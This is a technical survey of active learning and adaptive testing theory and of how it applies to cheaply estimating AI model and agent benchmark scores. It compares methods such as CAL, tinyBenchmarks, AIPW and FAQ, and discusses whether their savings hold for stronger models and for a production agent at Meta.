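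Dasgupta proved in 2004 that generalized binary search needs, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many queries as the best possible strategy, where p is the initial probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 28. This upper limit is loose, and the rule is optimal on the ladder. But the guarantee is only relative to the best strategy, which can itself need many queries. On the hidden-failure problem, generalized binary search is as good as any other method and still needs up to 99 queries.

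Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause later explained why looking one step ahead works well here. Let a be the total probability of the surviving hypotheses that predict a pass, and b the total for those that predict a failure. A pass eliminates b and a failure eliminates a, so the query eliminates 2ab/(a + b) on average. If a and b are both 50%, that is 50 percentage points. If earlier queries have already reduced them to 20% and 10%, it is about 13 points. This average can never rise as hypotheses are eliminated, so a query skipped now will not become more valuable later. Golovin and Krause called this property adaptive submodularity. This property fails in the problems Hassoon and Dredze studied, where building a microscope or a mock shop makes a previously impossible query available.

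Robert Nowak gave geometric conditions under which generalized binary search needs only a constant multiple of log₂ N queries, even in the worst case. Roughly, the tester must be able to move between queries in small steps that each change the predictions of only a few hypotheses, and the predictions must balance out overall. On a long ladder, nearly every level predicts a pass on the easiest task and a failure on the hardest, and each step up changes the prediction of one level, so some task in between must split the levels almost evenly. The hidden-failure class also allows small steps, but every task splits its hypotheses 99 to 1.

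*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) gives a formula that covers both situations. A learner tries to identify a program by asking for its output on chosen inputs, starting with probabilities from a language model. If the true program starts with probability p and every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information, the learner needs at most (1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p)) queries, rounded down, plus one. With p = 1/1,000 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 18 queries. In the hidden-failure problem with 100 tasks, the first passed task provides only 0.0145 bits, so the limit rises to about 390, which isn't useful because there are only 100 tasks to run.

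A learner could instead draw inputs at random and accept a program that agrees with every answer. The number of answers it needs then grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of inputs on which the accepted program may be wrong. The limit on adaptive queries does not depend on ε. The adaptive learner still needs an equally large set of inputs to choose from, but it runs the target only on those it selects.

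### Skipping queries with a known result

David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner proposed a less demanding strategy in 1994, now called CAL after their initials. The tester works through a stream of random items as follows:

1. Start with every hypothesis in the class.
2. Take the next item and check whether any two surviving hypotheses predict different results.
3. If they do, run the item and eliminate the hypotheses that were wrong.
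4. If they all agree, record the predicted result without running the item.

CAL never looks for a particularly informative query, and Hanneke writes that some researchers call this style "mellow" active learning. It still saves many queries on a simple class. Suppose a system can summarize every document up to some unknown length and none above it, and the tester has 1,000 documents of different lengths in random order. CAL queries a document only if its length is between the longest known success and the shortest known failure, and each query narrows this gap. If the true limit is near the middle, CAL queries about 14 of the 1,000 documents, while halving would query 10.

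*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) relates this saving to the size of the smallest subset of the responses that leaves the same version space as all of them together. For the document limit, the longest success and the shortest failure are enough. In the hidden-failure problem, no pass in a run of passes can be left out, because each eliminates a hypothesis that no other pass does. CAL always makes at least as many queries as there are responses in this subset, and with high probability it exceeds that number only by logarithmic factors.

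### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient in 2007 to predict how many queries such methods need. For each r, the calculation covers all the hypotheses that differ from the true one on at most a share r of the items. It finds the share of items on which at least two of these hypotheses disagree, and divides that share by r. The coefficient, θ, is the largest value of this ratio over all r above a chosen minimum, and is never less than 1.

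Suppose the true limit in the summarizing example is at the 60th percentile of document length, and r is 5%. The hypotheses within this distance of the true one have limits between the 55th and 65th percentiles. For each document in that range, at least two of these hypotheses disagree. The range contains 10% of all documents, so the ratio is 10/5 = 2. Smaller values of r give the same ratio, and larger values never give a higher one, so θ = 2.

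For the hidden failure among 100 tasks, any two hypotheses differ on exactly two tasks, so r = 2% includes the whole class. Every task has some hypotheses that disagree on it, so θ = 100/2 = 50. For a narrow band of failures, θ can be as large as 1/r, because a band of width r could be anywhere.

Many practical classes, such as halfspaces, fall in between. A halfspace is a rule that gives each feature of a task a weight and predicts a pass if the weighted sum is above a cutoff. Wiener and colleagues cite a result that θ is within a factor of 4 of π√k for k features when the cutoff is zero and the tasks are spread evenly in all directions. This holds unless the minimum r is so large that 1/r is less than π√k. With 100 features, π√k is about 31.

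If one of the hypotheses is exactly right and the responses contain no noise, the number of queries each approach needs grows as follows, where d is the VC dimension, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding that error.

| Method | Growth in the number of queries |
|---|---|
| Random items | [d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε |
| CAL | θ × [d ln θ + ln(ln(1/ε)/δ)] × ln(1/ε) |

The formulas omit constant factors, so they show only how the number of queries grows. When ε falls from 1% to 0.1%, the random tester needs more than ten times as many queries. With a small θ, CAL needs only about one and a half to two times as many. But if θ grows like 1/ε, as it can for narrow bands, the formula for CAL does not guarantee any saving.

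### When no hypothesis fits well

The savings shrink if even the best hypothesis is sometimes wrong. Let ν be the share of items that the best hypothesis predicts wrongly. Another hypothesis with the same error rate may be wrong on entirely different items, so the two can disagree on up to 2ν of the items, and the tester cannot safely eliminate either. By the definition of θ, the items on which at least one hypothesis this close to the best one disagrees with it can make up a share of up to 2θν. The tester has to keep running items from that region however long the test lasts.

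*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) proves a limit of this form for its method. Out of n items, the expected number of queries is at most about 2θνn, plus terms that grow roughly with √n. If θ = 2 and the best hypothesis has an error rate ν of 1%, the main term is 4% of the items. If ν is 5%, it is 20%. With θ = 10 and ν still at 5%, the main term reaches 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees any saving.

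Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the number of queries must include a term proportional to νn in the worst case. The gap between the chosen hypothesis and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items and therefore about four times as many queries, as it would with random testing. Without further assumptions about the noise, adaptive selection generally reduces the number of queries by no more than a constant factor.

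They also object to version spaces because a single mishap can eliminate the best hypothesis permanently. Their method never discards a hypothesis. It runs each item with a probability that depends on how much worse the best dissenting hypothesis has performed so far, then weights the result by the inverse of that probability, so a result that had a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times. This keeps the estimated error of every hypothesis unbiased, so the tester can reuse the data later with a different hypothesis class. The tester can't do this with results collected by CAL, because they are heavily biased toward disputed items.

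Hanneke and Yang obtain a more encouraging result for Tsybakov noise, a standard assumption that limits how many items have nearly even odds of passing or failing. Outside the assumption's extreme cases, the best adaptive method eventually needs fewer queries than random testing for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method repeats queries to find out how noisy each item is, and avoids using too many on items with nearly even odds.

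For AI systems, the effect of noise depends on whether errors are independent across runs or persistent. Suppose a system follows the ladder exactly, except that each run has an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong result. Each query then provides at most 0.53 bits, so finding one of 16 levels takes at least about 7.5 queries on average instead of four. The number of queries roughly doubles, but it still grows with the logarithm of the number of levels. Repeating queries does not help against persistent errors, which made up most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors in the study by Kelly and colleagues. With strong models, choosing an adequate hypothesis class may therefore matter more.

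### Prepared items and constructed queries

CAL and adaptive ability tests select items from an existing pool, while AIA constructs whatever query it needs. This can save far more queries because the pool may not contain an item that splits the surviving hypotheses.

Suppose an agent completes a task in one software configuration and fails in another that differs in 64 settings. The tester can build a configuration halfway between them, with 32 of the settings changed. If the agent passes there, at least one switch from pass to fail lies among the remaining 32 changes. If it fails, at least one lies among the first 32. By repeating this halving, the tester can find one setting whose change turns a pass into a failure in six queries. A tester who changed the settings one by one in a fixed order and chose every query in advance would have to run all 63 intermediate configurations. The method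 works even if the result switches several times along the way, because any path from a pass to a failure contains at least one switch from pass to fail. It requires stable responses and finds only one such setting at a time.

Theorists call a function that depends on only k of its inputs a k-junta, and many methods for recognizing k-juntas use this halving step. *Testable Testing* (2026) cites a result that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with k if the tester must choose them all in advance and knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed. Adaptive methods for the same problem need a number of queries that grows only as a power of k.

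*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) defines a general measure for constructed queries. The measure is the number of queries that a single adaptive strategy needs to determine the results on any m items, whichever hypothesis is true. If this number grows only logarithmically with m, learning theory guarantees an exponential saving for classes with a finite VC dimension. According to the paper, the measure is difficult to calculate.

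Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, asks when a large pool is as good as free construction. He studies halfspaces with n features. With constructed queries, a tester needs a number that grows roughly with n log(1/ε), however the tasks are distributed. For halfspaces with a cutoff of zero, a pool nearly matches this if the distribution of tasks meets two conditions:

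- No flat boundary through the origin contains a positive share of the tasks.
- The pool has a chance of containing tasks close to every direction or its exact opposite. (An opposite task is just as useful, because reversing every feature reverses the result.)

Under these conditions, the tester can first use the pool to estimate, without running any tasks, how close tasks are likely to lie to the unknown boundary. The tester then works out which query it would ideally construct and runs the pool item that points in almost the same direction. The two can have different results only if the boundary passes between them, and a large enough pool makes that unlikely for the queries that matter. This method increases the number of queries by a factor of log³ n.

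Sharma proves that both conditions are necessary. If either fails, there are distributions for which the tester needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε even with an unlimited pool, compared with log(1/ε) for constructed queries. At an error of 0.1%, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 queries against 10. The pool may also have to be enormous, because its size in Sharma's method grows exponentially with the number of features, even when the tasks are spread evenly. With three or more features, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution meets both conditions but still requires about 1/ε queries.

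These results count only the items the tester runs, as if the rest of the pool took almost no work to build. That is reasonable for web pages or photographs, but an agent task needs its own environment and a way to check the outcome before anyone can add it to a pool. Few agent benchmarks have more than a few hundred tasks, so a tester cannot expect to find a task close to every query they want to run. The missing items are often the ones near the limit of the system's ability, as with o1 and the medical question bank. Constructed queries avoid this shortage if the tester can score them automatically, as AIA does without an answer key.

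More informative responses can also make up for a limited pool. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) lets the learner ask which of two items is further from the boundary. For halfspaces, this reduces the number of queries from about the number of items in the pool to about its logarithm. The items must have a clear margin or a short numerical description; otherwise, the worst case still requires about as many queries as there are items. A model's confidence in its answers might provide such comparisons, but only if confidence reliably falls as items approach the limit of the model's ability.

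### Adaptive tests with conditional queries

The examples so far assign one predicted result to each query. *Hypothesis Testing with Conditional Queries* (2026) instead treats hypotheses as classes of probability distributions over N possible outcomes. It uses this model to study whether testers should fix all their queries in advance or choose later ones based on earlier responses. In a conditional query, the tester names a set of outcomes and receives one drawn at random from the system's distribution restricted to that set. For example, a tester could restrict a language model to the answers "Paris" and "Lyon" and see which one it produces.

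Adaptive selection can save many queries on closely related problems, such as testing whether all N outcomes are equally likely. With ordinary random outcomes, the number of queries needed grows with √N, which is 1,000 for a million outcomes. *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* (2026) shows that conditional queries fixed in advance reduce this to roughly log N, or about 20. With adaptive conditional queries, the number needed does not depend on N.

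The adaptive tester first draws an outcome from the system in the ordinary way, so it is probably one the system favors. The tester then picks a second outcome uniformly at random, which is probably one the system neglects if the distribution is very uneven. Next, the tester restricts the system to these two outcomes and queries it repeatedly to see whether it prefers the first. A tester who fixes the pairs in advance doesn't know which outcomes the system favors, so few of the pairs will reveal such a preference.

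| Question about the system's distribution | Conditional queries fixed in advance | Adaptive conditional queries |
|---|---|---|
| Are all N outcomes equally likely? | About log N | Independent of N |
| Do two systems have the same distribution? | About log N | At least √(log log N) |
| How many outcomes can occur? | At least log N | A power of log log N |

The adaptive results in the last two rows come from Acharya, Canonne and Kamath (2018). The quantity log log N grows extremely slowly. In base 2, it is about 4.3 for a million outcomes and 4.9 for a billion.

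Applying these results to a language model requires access to the restricted distribution, which a tester can calculate if they can see the probability of every possible answer. Telling the model to choose between two answers is a different query, because the instruction may change which one the model is more likely to give.

In other problems, adaptivity can save only a limited number of queries. Suppose the tester wants to learn a general property of a network by asking whether particular pairs of points are linked. An adaptive tester who makes q queries asks about at most 2q points. A non-adaptive tester can pick 2q points at random and query every pair among them, which takes about 2q² queries and provides at least as much information, because the property doesn't depend on how the points are labeled. *Testing MAX-CUT in the Adjacency Matrix Model* (2026) studies how well a network can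 be divided into two groups so that most links run between them. Estimating this with error ε takes about 1/ε⁴ queries if they are fixed in advance, and at least about 1/ε³ if they are chosen adaptively. At an error of 10%, adaptivity can therefore reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of about 10, ignoring constants.

### What carries over to AI agents

The largest theoretical savings require stable responses, equal query costs and a known hypothesis class. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) surveys the setting in which every response is correct. Agents built on language models do not meet this condition, but independent random errors do relatively little damage, as the noisy ladder shows.

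*Noisy Interactive Graph Search* (Linghu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) handles unreliable responses in a related problem, finding the right category for an image by asking people questions such as whether it shows a vehicle. The method estimates each person's expertise and each question's difficulty during the search. On two datasets, it improved accuracy by up to 52% over earlier methods and cut costs by up to a factor of eight. An agent that changes during the test is harder to handle, because a hypothesis eliminated earlier may have become true.

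Assuming that every query costs the same is a poor approximation for agent tasks. Generalized binary search, like expected information gain, can account for unequal costs by dividing each query's score by its cost. The log₂ N limit is then a poor guide to total cost because it applies to the number of queries, and ten long tasks can cost more than 100 short ones.

The hypothesis class is the most serious difficulty, because enlarging it can raise the number of queries needed far above the log₂ N limit. Doubling the number of hypotheses raises the limit by only one query, but the extra hypotheses may be hidden exceptions. Suppose a ladder has 100 tasks and the system is allowed one exception, a task whose result does not fit its level. The class grows from 101 hypotheses to about 10,000, and the limit rises from 7 queries to 14. But a tester who has to rule out any exception has to run all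 100 tasks, because any of them could be the exception.

Real systems have such exceptions, like the one question variant that most models failed in the study by Kelly and colleagues. A tester can accept that rare exceptions will go unnoticed, find the level in about seven queries and use the remaining queries for random checks. If 10% of the tasks do not fit the ladder, 20 random checks have about an 88% chance of including at least one such task. If 1% do not fit, the chance is about 20%.

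## Whether savings hold for models stronger than those used for calibration

Adaptive ability tests and chosen subsets rely on assumptions drawn from earlier models' results. But developers most need quick estimates for new models, which are often stronger than any of those earlier models.

Zhang and colleagues examined this question in a paper at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They compared 11 ways of estimating a model's full score on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results from at least 84 models. Each method could use all the results from earlier models, but results on only 50 items from each tested model. The simplest method averaged the results on 50 random items. Four came from earlier work (two versions each of anchor points and the item response method in *tinyBenchmarks*), and the other six were new to this problem.

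### Similar models and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues divided the models in two ways. In one, a random three quarters served as the earlier models and the rest as the tested models, so the two groups were alike. In the other, the weakest half served as the earlier models and the top 30% as the tested models. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods. The last method adds a correction to the plain average.

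| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random items, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

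With similar models, regression on a random sample reduced the error by a mean of 37% compared with the plain average, while the tinyBenchmarks method reduced it by 30%. Searching through 10,000 subsets raised the reduction only to 42%. As with DISCO and mRMR, most of the gain came from predicting the score rather than choosing the items.

Zhang and colleagues also write that a random sample beats every other method if it has twice as many items. Their averages contradict this for models similar to those used for calibration. Regression on 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items, so it saved more than half the queries.

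With stronger models, nine of the ten alternatives had a larger average error than the plain average. Regression's error was about three times the plain average's. Going from 50 to 200 items cut the plain average's error by more than half but reduced regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so most of regression's error must be a consistent bias. The bias probably arises because the regression was fitted only to weak models, and its penalty on large weights pulls every prediction toward those models' average score.

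Bowyer and colleagues found that their best method, which had an error of 10.5 points in the same kind of test, also ranked the strong models poorly. Its Kendall's tau fell from 0.84 with similar models to 0.51, while random sampling's stayed at about 0.76. When they drew the earlier models from the weakest 70%, leaving no gap below the tested models, the method's error was still 7.6 points. The tinyBenchmarks method had a much lower error of 3.4 points, but random sampling's was lower still, at 3.1.

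*Zipbench* (2026) reports smaller errors in a milder test. Its method chose items using the weakest 75% of models. On the stronger ones, its average error was 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 8.7 for anchor points. The comparison does not include a plain random sample, so it does not show whether the method saved any queries.

### How similarity affects the error

Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each tested model was to the earlier ones. Two accurate models will agree on many items by chance, so the measure counts only the agreement beyond that:

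Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, if two models each pass 80% of the items and their results are unrelated, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues averaged this similarity over all the earlier models. They also adjusted the errors because scores near 0% or 100% are easier to estimate.

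For almost every method, the error was larger for tested models less similar to the earlier ones. With regression on random items, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Plain random sampling showed no such pattern, as expected, because it doesn't use earlier models.

Estimates can stay accurate for a model from an unfamiliar developer. Bowyer and colleagues held out one family of models at a time, such as Qwen or Llama, and tested it with items chosen using the other families' results. Their best method had an average error of 1.5 points, the same as for familiar families. The tinyBenchmarks method's error rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.1 points. In their experiments, a new level of performance increased error far more than a new family did.

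### Choosing the most similar earlier models

If dissimilar models cause the errors, a tester can try to use only the earlier models that behave most like the new one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, do this with a method called TailoredBench:

1. Every new model answers the same ten items, which the tester chooses by clustering the earlier models' results.
2. The tester finds the earlier models whose results on these ten items are closest to the new model's.
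3. The tester clusters the whole benchmark again using only those models' results. This produces 10 to 30 further items for the new model, each representing a group of similar items.
4. The tester estimates the result on every other item from the item that represents it, adjusting for how much easier or harder the similar models found it.

The new model's first ten results determine which items it receives next, so this is a simple adaptive test with two stages. Yuan and colleagues tried it on five benchmarks with more than 300 models in total. With 30 items per model, the average error was 2.7 points, compared with 3.9 for tinyBenchmarks and 5.9 for random sampling. Across test lengths from 20 to 40 items, the error was 31.4% lower than with the best earlier method. On HellaSwag, the advantage over tinyBenchmarks disappeared at 150 items, where both had an error of 1.2 points.

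These results come from random splits, so the new models resembled the earlier ones. Yuan and colleagues also tested Llama models on GSM8K, with and without other Llama models among the earlier ones. Without them, TailoredBench's error rose from 2.2 to 3.1 points, and tinyBenchmarks' error from 3.8 to 6.4. This effect is larger than the one Bowyer and colleagues found for new families, but it comes from one benchmark with only 30 items per model.

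Neither experiment tests TailoredBench on stronger models, and there are reasons to expect it to have difficulty with them. The method selects the same number of earlier models for every new one, even if none is a close match. A very strong model might also pass all of the first ten items. It would then look identical to every earlier model that passed them all, and the tester would learn little about which of those it most resembles.

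### Adaptive ability tests on later models

All 11 methods in the study by Zhang and colleagues choose their items before the test and give every tested model the same ones, so the study cannot show how well adaptive selection works on stronger models. It is still relevant to how adaptive tests estimate scores, because ATLAS, like one version of tinyBenchmarks, uses an item response model to predict results on items the tested model has not attempted. That version of tinyBenchmarks had an error of 5.1 points on stronger models, compared with 4.6 for random sampling. An adaptive test that predicts scores this way could lose its savings too, but the result gives no reason to expect errors as large as those from regression. An item response model can place a new system above all earlier ones on its ability scale, which gives some basis for predicting a higher score.

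Adaptive selection could make the estimate better or worse. It can give a strong model the hardest items in the bank, while a fixed subset chosen from weak models' results may contain few items that challenge a strong model. But the estimated difficulty and discrimination of the hardest items are also the least certain. If the weaker half of 84 models attempted an item and 5% of them passed, both estimates depend on two passes. With so few passes, discrimination is more likely to be overestimated, which misleads adaptive selection.

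Li and colleagues tested ATLAS on later models by calibrating ARC's items on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then testing 322 released after that. With a target standard error of 0.1, the average error in ability was 0.126, which is 50% larger than the 0.084 they found when they split the models at random. The error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 percentage points, so calibration was less accurate for later models but still useful. If inaccurate estimates of the items' properties caused the extra error, a longer test may not remove it.

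This is encouraging evidence for adaptive tests, but it does not settle whether the savings hold for stronger models. Later models are not always stronger, and the experiment has no random sample for comparison. Li and colleagues also measured the ability error against an estimate from the whole item bank, which relies on the same calibration. If an item is much easier for new models than for old ones, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction, and comparing them will not reveal the shared error.

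A new model can also be too strong for every item in the bank, as o1 was for the medical questions. For such cases, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes an adaptive test that generates new items near the limit of the model's ability. A panel of reference models attempts these items, and the tester uses the results to place the items on the existing scale. This avoids recalibrating the whole bank, but the panel may be too weak. If every reference model fails an item, the tester knows that the item is hard but not how hard, so the panel needs at least a few strong models.

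### Correcting predictions with a random sample

The one method that beat random sampling on stronger models was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). An item's propensity is its chance of selection, and the general method gives more weight to results that had a low chance of selection. In a simple random sample, every item has the same chance, and the formula reduces to:

Estimated score = average result on the sample + (average prediction for the whole suite − average prediction for the sample)

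Suppose a new model passes 35 of 50 random items, or 70%. Predictions based on earlier models average 60% for those 50 items and 64% for the whole suite. This suggests the sample was slightly harder than the suite, so the tester adds four points and estimates a score of 74%. The predictions were ten points too low on the sampled items because the new model is stronger than expected. If they are also ten points too low on the rest of the suite, the error cancels, because the correction uses only the difference between the two averages.

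Zhang and colleagues make the predictions by fitting a separate regression for each new model, using the sampled items to relate its result on an item to the earlier models' results on that item. The regression that failed on stronger models was instead fitted to the earlier models, relating their results on the sample to their full scores. Applying it to a new model required assuming that the same relationship held.

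With 50 items, AIPW reduced the error on stronger models by an average of 12.6% compared with random sampling, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. This made it about as accurate as random sampling with 65 items. For models similar to those used for calibration, the reduction was 30.4%. The gain depends on how closely the predictions correlate with the real results. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the variance by at most 25% and the typical error by at most 13%. The gain also shrinks as the sample covers more of the suite. With 200 items, the error reduction for stronger models was only 2.3%.

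Bowyer and colleagues found a similarly small advantage on stronger models, with an error of 2.9 points for AIPW and 3.1 for random sampling, and overlapping uncertainty ranges. If the predictions are poor, the correction can perform worse than the ordinary method. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which presents a closely related method, an analysis of deforestation with a deliberately weak predictor needed 40 labeled data points to reach its conclusion, compared with 35 for the ordinary method.

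### Adaptive selection with valid error margins

AIPW in this form chooses its items at random. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, combine the same kind of correction with adaptive selection. Their method, Factorized Active Querying (FAQ), estimates a model's score on a whole suite and gives a confidence interval for it. It works as follows:

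1. Using earlier results, describe each question and each model by a short list of numbers, called factors. A model's chance of passing a question depends on how well their factors match.
2. Start the new model with the average factors of the earlier models.
3. Give every question a probability of selection. Questions get a higher probability if their result is hard to predict or if it would reveal a lot about the new model's factors. Every question keeps at least a small chance.
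4. Draw a question, run it, and update the new model's factors.
5. Calculate a corrected estimate for that round, then repeat until the budget runs out. The final estimate is the average over all the rounds.

Suppose the current predictions for a suite's questions average 62%. The tester draws a question that was twice as likely to be selected as in a uniform draw, and the model has a predicted 70% chance of passing it. If the model fails, the result is 70 points below the prediction. The tester halves this difference because the question was twice as likely to be drawn, so the estimate for the round is 62 − 35 = 27%. If the model passes, the result is 30 points above the prediction, and the estimate is 62 + 15 = 77%. Estimates from single rounds vary widely, but their average is unbiased.

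This remains true even if the factors describe the new model badly. The predictions are then less accurate, which widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. The guarantee for the interval is approximate and requires many queries. A simple bound that holds for any number of queries is useless in practice, because even with 1,200 queries it allows an error of 157 percentage points in either direction.

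Wu and colleagues sorted 4,400 models from a public leaderboard by release date, then tested FAQ on the newer half using earlier results from the older half. They used two suites, MMLU-Pro with 12,000 questions and a combination of five benchmarks with 9,500 questions in total. They ran each test 100 times per model, using between 2.5% and 25% of the suite's questions.

With complete results for the older models, FAQ's confidence intervals were as narrow as those from uniform random sampling with four to five times as many queries. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 queries with FAQ matched about 7,500 with uniform sampling. FAQ was also 1.8 to 2.4 times as efficient as the best of several other corrected methods, even though Wu and colleagues chose those methods' settings after seeing the results. FAQ's 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, including for the newest and most accurate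 models.

The saving over an ordinary random sample may be less than fivefold. In Wu and colleagues' formula for uniform sampling, each question enters the test independently with the same probability, and the tester divides the number of passes by the planned number of questions. The actual number of questions varies, which adds noise. If they used this formula to calculate the baseline's variance, that variance is 1/(1 − p) times that of a fixed-size sample, where p is the model's accuracy. For a model with 40% accuracy, a fivefold saving would then be threefold. The comparison with the other corrected methods should be less affected, because most of them subtract a prediction before averaging.

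Splitting the models by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, but it is an easier test than predicting the top 30% from the weakest half. The main savings are averages over all the newer models, so they could be smaller for the strongest ones. Even so, FAQ provides the best evidence so far that adaptive selection can save queries on new models and still give valid results if those models differ from the old ones.

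The savings still depend on having useful earlier results. FAQ remained well ahead of the other methods when 12% to 42% of those results were available, but had only a slight advantage with 0.1%. For GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Wu and colleagues used no earlier results and instead estimated each question's factors from MMLU-Pro questions with similar text. FAQ was then at most 1.32 times as efficient as uniform sampling. They acknowledge that FAQ cannot be expected to beat uniform sampling without any relevant information.

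### Eliminating hypotheses about a stronger agent

Defenders of elimination can reply that their method doesn't need earlier models for calibration. AIA constructs its own queries from the user's vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on item difficulties that could go out of date or a question bank that could be exhausted. If the vocabulary can describe a stronger agent, that agent is one of the hypotheses in the class, and the guarantee applies to it as it does to a weaker one.

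But a stronger agent may behave in ways that the vocabulary cannot express. Suppose the vocabulary records only whether a package is at the depot. An old delivery robot could load a package only if it was there, so AIA could describe the robot correctly. A new version also fetches packages from the building next door. AIA can then reach either of two wrong conclusions that fit the robot's responses, depending on which package the tester tries. If the package is next door, the robot succeeds, and AIA concludes that a package can be anywhere, even in another city. If the package is in another city, the robot fails, and AIA concludes that a package must be at the depot.

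This resembles the failure of calibrated tests, because in both cases the tester's assumptions came from weaker systems. But with elimination, a conflicting response can reveal the mistake, and repairing it may take fewer queries. Adding a predicate for the building next door would require about two more queries per action, while recalibrating an item bank requires results from many models. However, the tester must first run a query that exposes the gap, and AIA doesn't select queries for that purpose.

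The correction used in AIPW and FAQ could help here too. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee holds for any prediction method, so the predictions could come from a hypothesis that has survived elimination. Suppose this hypothesis predicts success on 80% of 1,000 delivery tasks, and the tester runs 50 of them chosen at random. The hypothesis predicts 41 successes among the 50 (82%), but the robot succeeds on only 36 (72%). The corrected estimate is 72 + (80 − 82) = 70%, and the mismatches also show that the hypothesis is wrong about some tasks. The tester must run these 50 tasks in addition to the discriminating queries.

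## Whether adaptive testing pays when each agent task is expensive

Testers have the strongest reason to save queries when they test agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, about $1.84 per run. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, Ndzomga found that the cost per task ranged from $0.08 to $32, depending on the model and the software around it.

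But agents make adaptive testing harder to justify. Most agent suites are small, so there are fewer queries to save, and calibration requires running many expensive agents on the whole suite. Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, and an adaptive test that runs one task at a time loses that speedup.

### Tests of a production agent at Meta

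She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, compared the main approaches on an agent in daily use at Meta. The agent answers questions about data for tens of thousands of people a month, and its developers retest it whenever they change its model, prompts or tools. The benchmark has 519 questions written by Meta's analysts, and a complete run takes about three hours. An automated grader marks each answer pass or fail.

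The data came from 574 runs over 52 days. She and Lin used the 287 runs from the first 28 days for calibration and the rest for testing. They looked up recorded results instead of running the agent again. To make the fixed subset cover the whole range of difficulty, they sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into equal groups and took the middle question from each. One adaptive test used the Rasch model, which estimates a single ability. The other estimated several abilities and chose questions by D-optimality. The figures in the table are average errors in percentage points.

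| Questions | Random | Fixed subset | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 | 5.07 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 | 2.81 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 | 1.97 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.03 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

With several abilities, the adaptive test beat random sampling at every length. Interpolating between She and Lin's results suggests that 100 adaptive questions were about as accurate as 180 random ones, and 200 about as accurate as 330. The adaptive test also ranked the runs better, putting about 91% of pairs in the right order with 100 questions, compared with about 88% for random sampling.

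As in earlier studies, some of the gain may come from how the tests were scored. She and Lin used the statistical model to predict results on the unasked questions in the adaptive tests, but scored the random samples by a plain average. A different fixed subset, which they built by clustering questions with similar past results, had an error of 2.77 points with 50 questions, slightly lower than the best adaptive test's. With 200 or more questions, it did worse than random sampling.

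They also tried reusing old results for questions that the agent had almost always passed or failed in the previous week. This gave poor estimates of scores. Running 69% of the questions gave an error of 1.54 points, while a random sample of 67% had an error of 0.93. One likely reason is that the method rounds pass rates, so a question that the agent passes 95% of the time counts as a certain pass. Rankings were less affected, probably because the same rounding applied to every run on a given day.

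### Why one ability is not enough with few questions

With 50 questions, the one-ability test was much worse than a random sample, and chance alone can't explain its error of 6.46 points. Fifty well-matched questions give a standard error of 0.28 on the ability scale, and in the Rasch model one unit of ability changes the predicted score by at most 25 points. If the Rasch model were right, the standard error of the score would be at most about 7 points and the average error at most about 5.7. The model therefore probably fits this agent badly.

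The Rasch test selects questions the agent has a roughly even chance of answering correctly, regardless of subject. Suppose many of these questions use the same database, and an update breaks the agent's access to it. The resulting failures lower the test's estimate of the agent's general ability, so it predicts more failures on hundreds of questions that don't use the database. A random sample would include database questions only in proportion to their share of the benchmark. If the model measures several abilities, D-optimal selection avoids this problem by switching to other kinds of questions.

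Every test also starts from the same estimated ability, and all the runs come from versions of one agent, so most runs probably received nearly the same first 50 questions. If those questions were unrepresentative, most of the 287 estimates would be wrong in the same direction. This explanation fits the results, since the error barely changed between 30 and 50 questions (6.50 and 6.46 points), then fell to 3.51 with 75.

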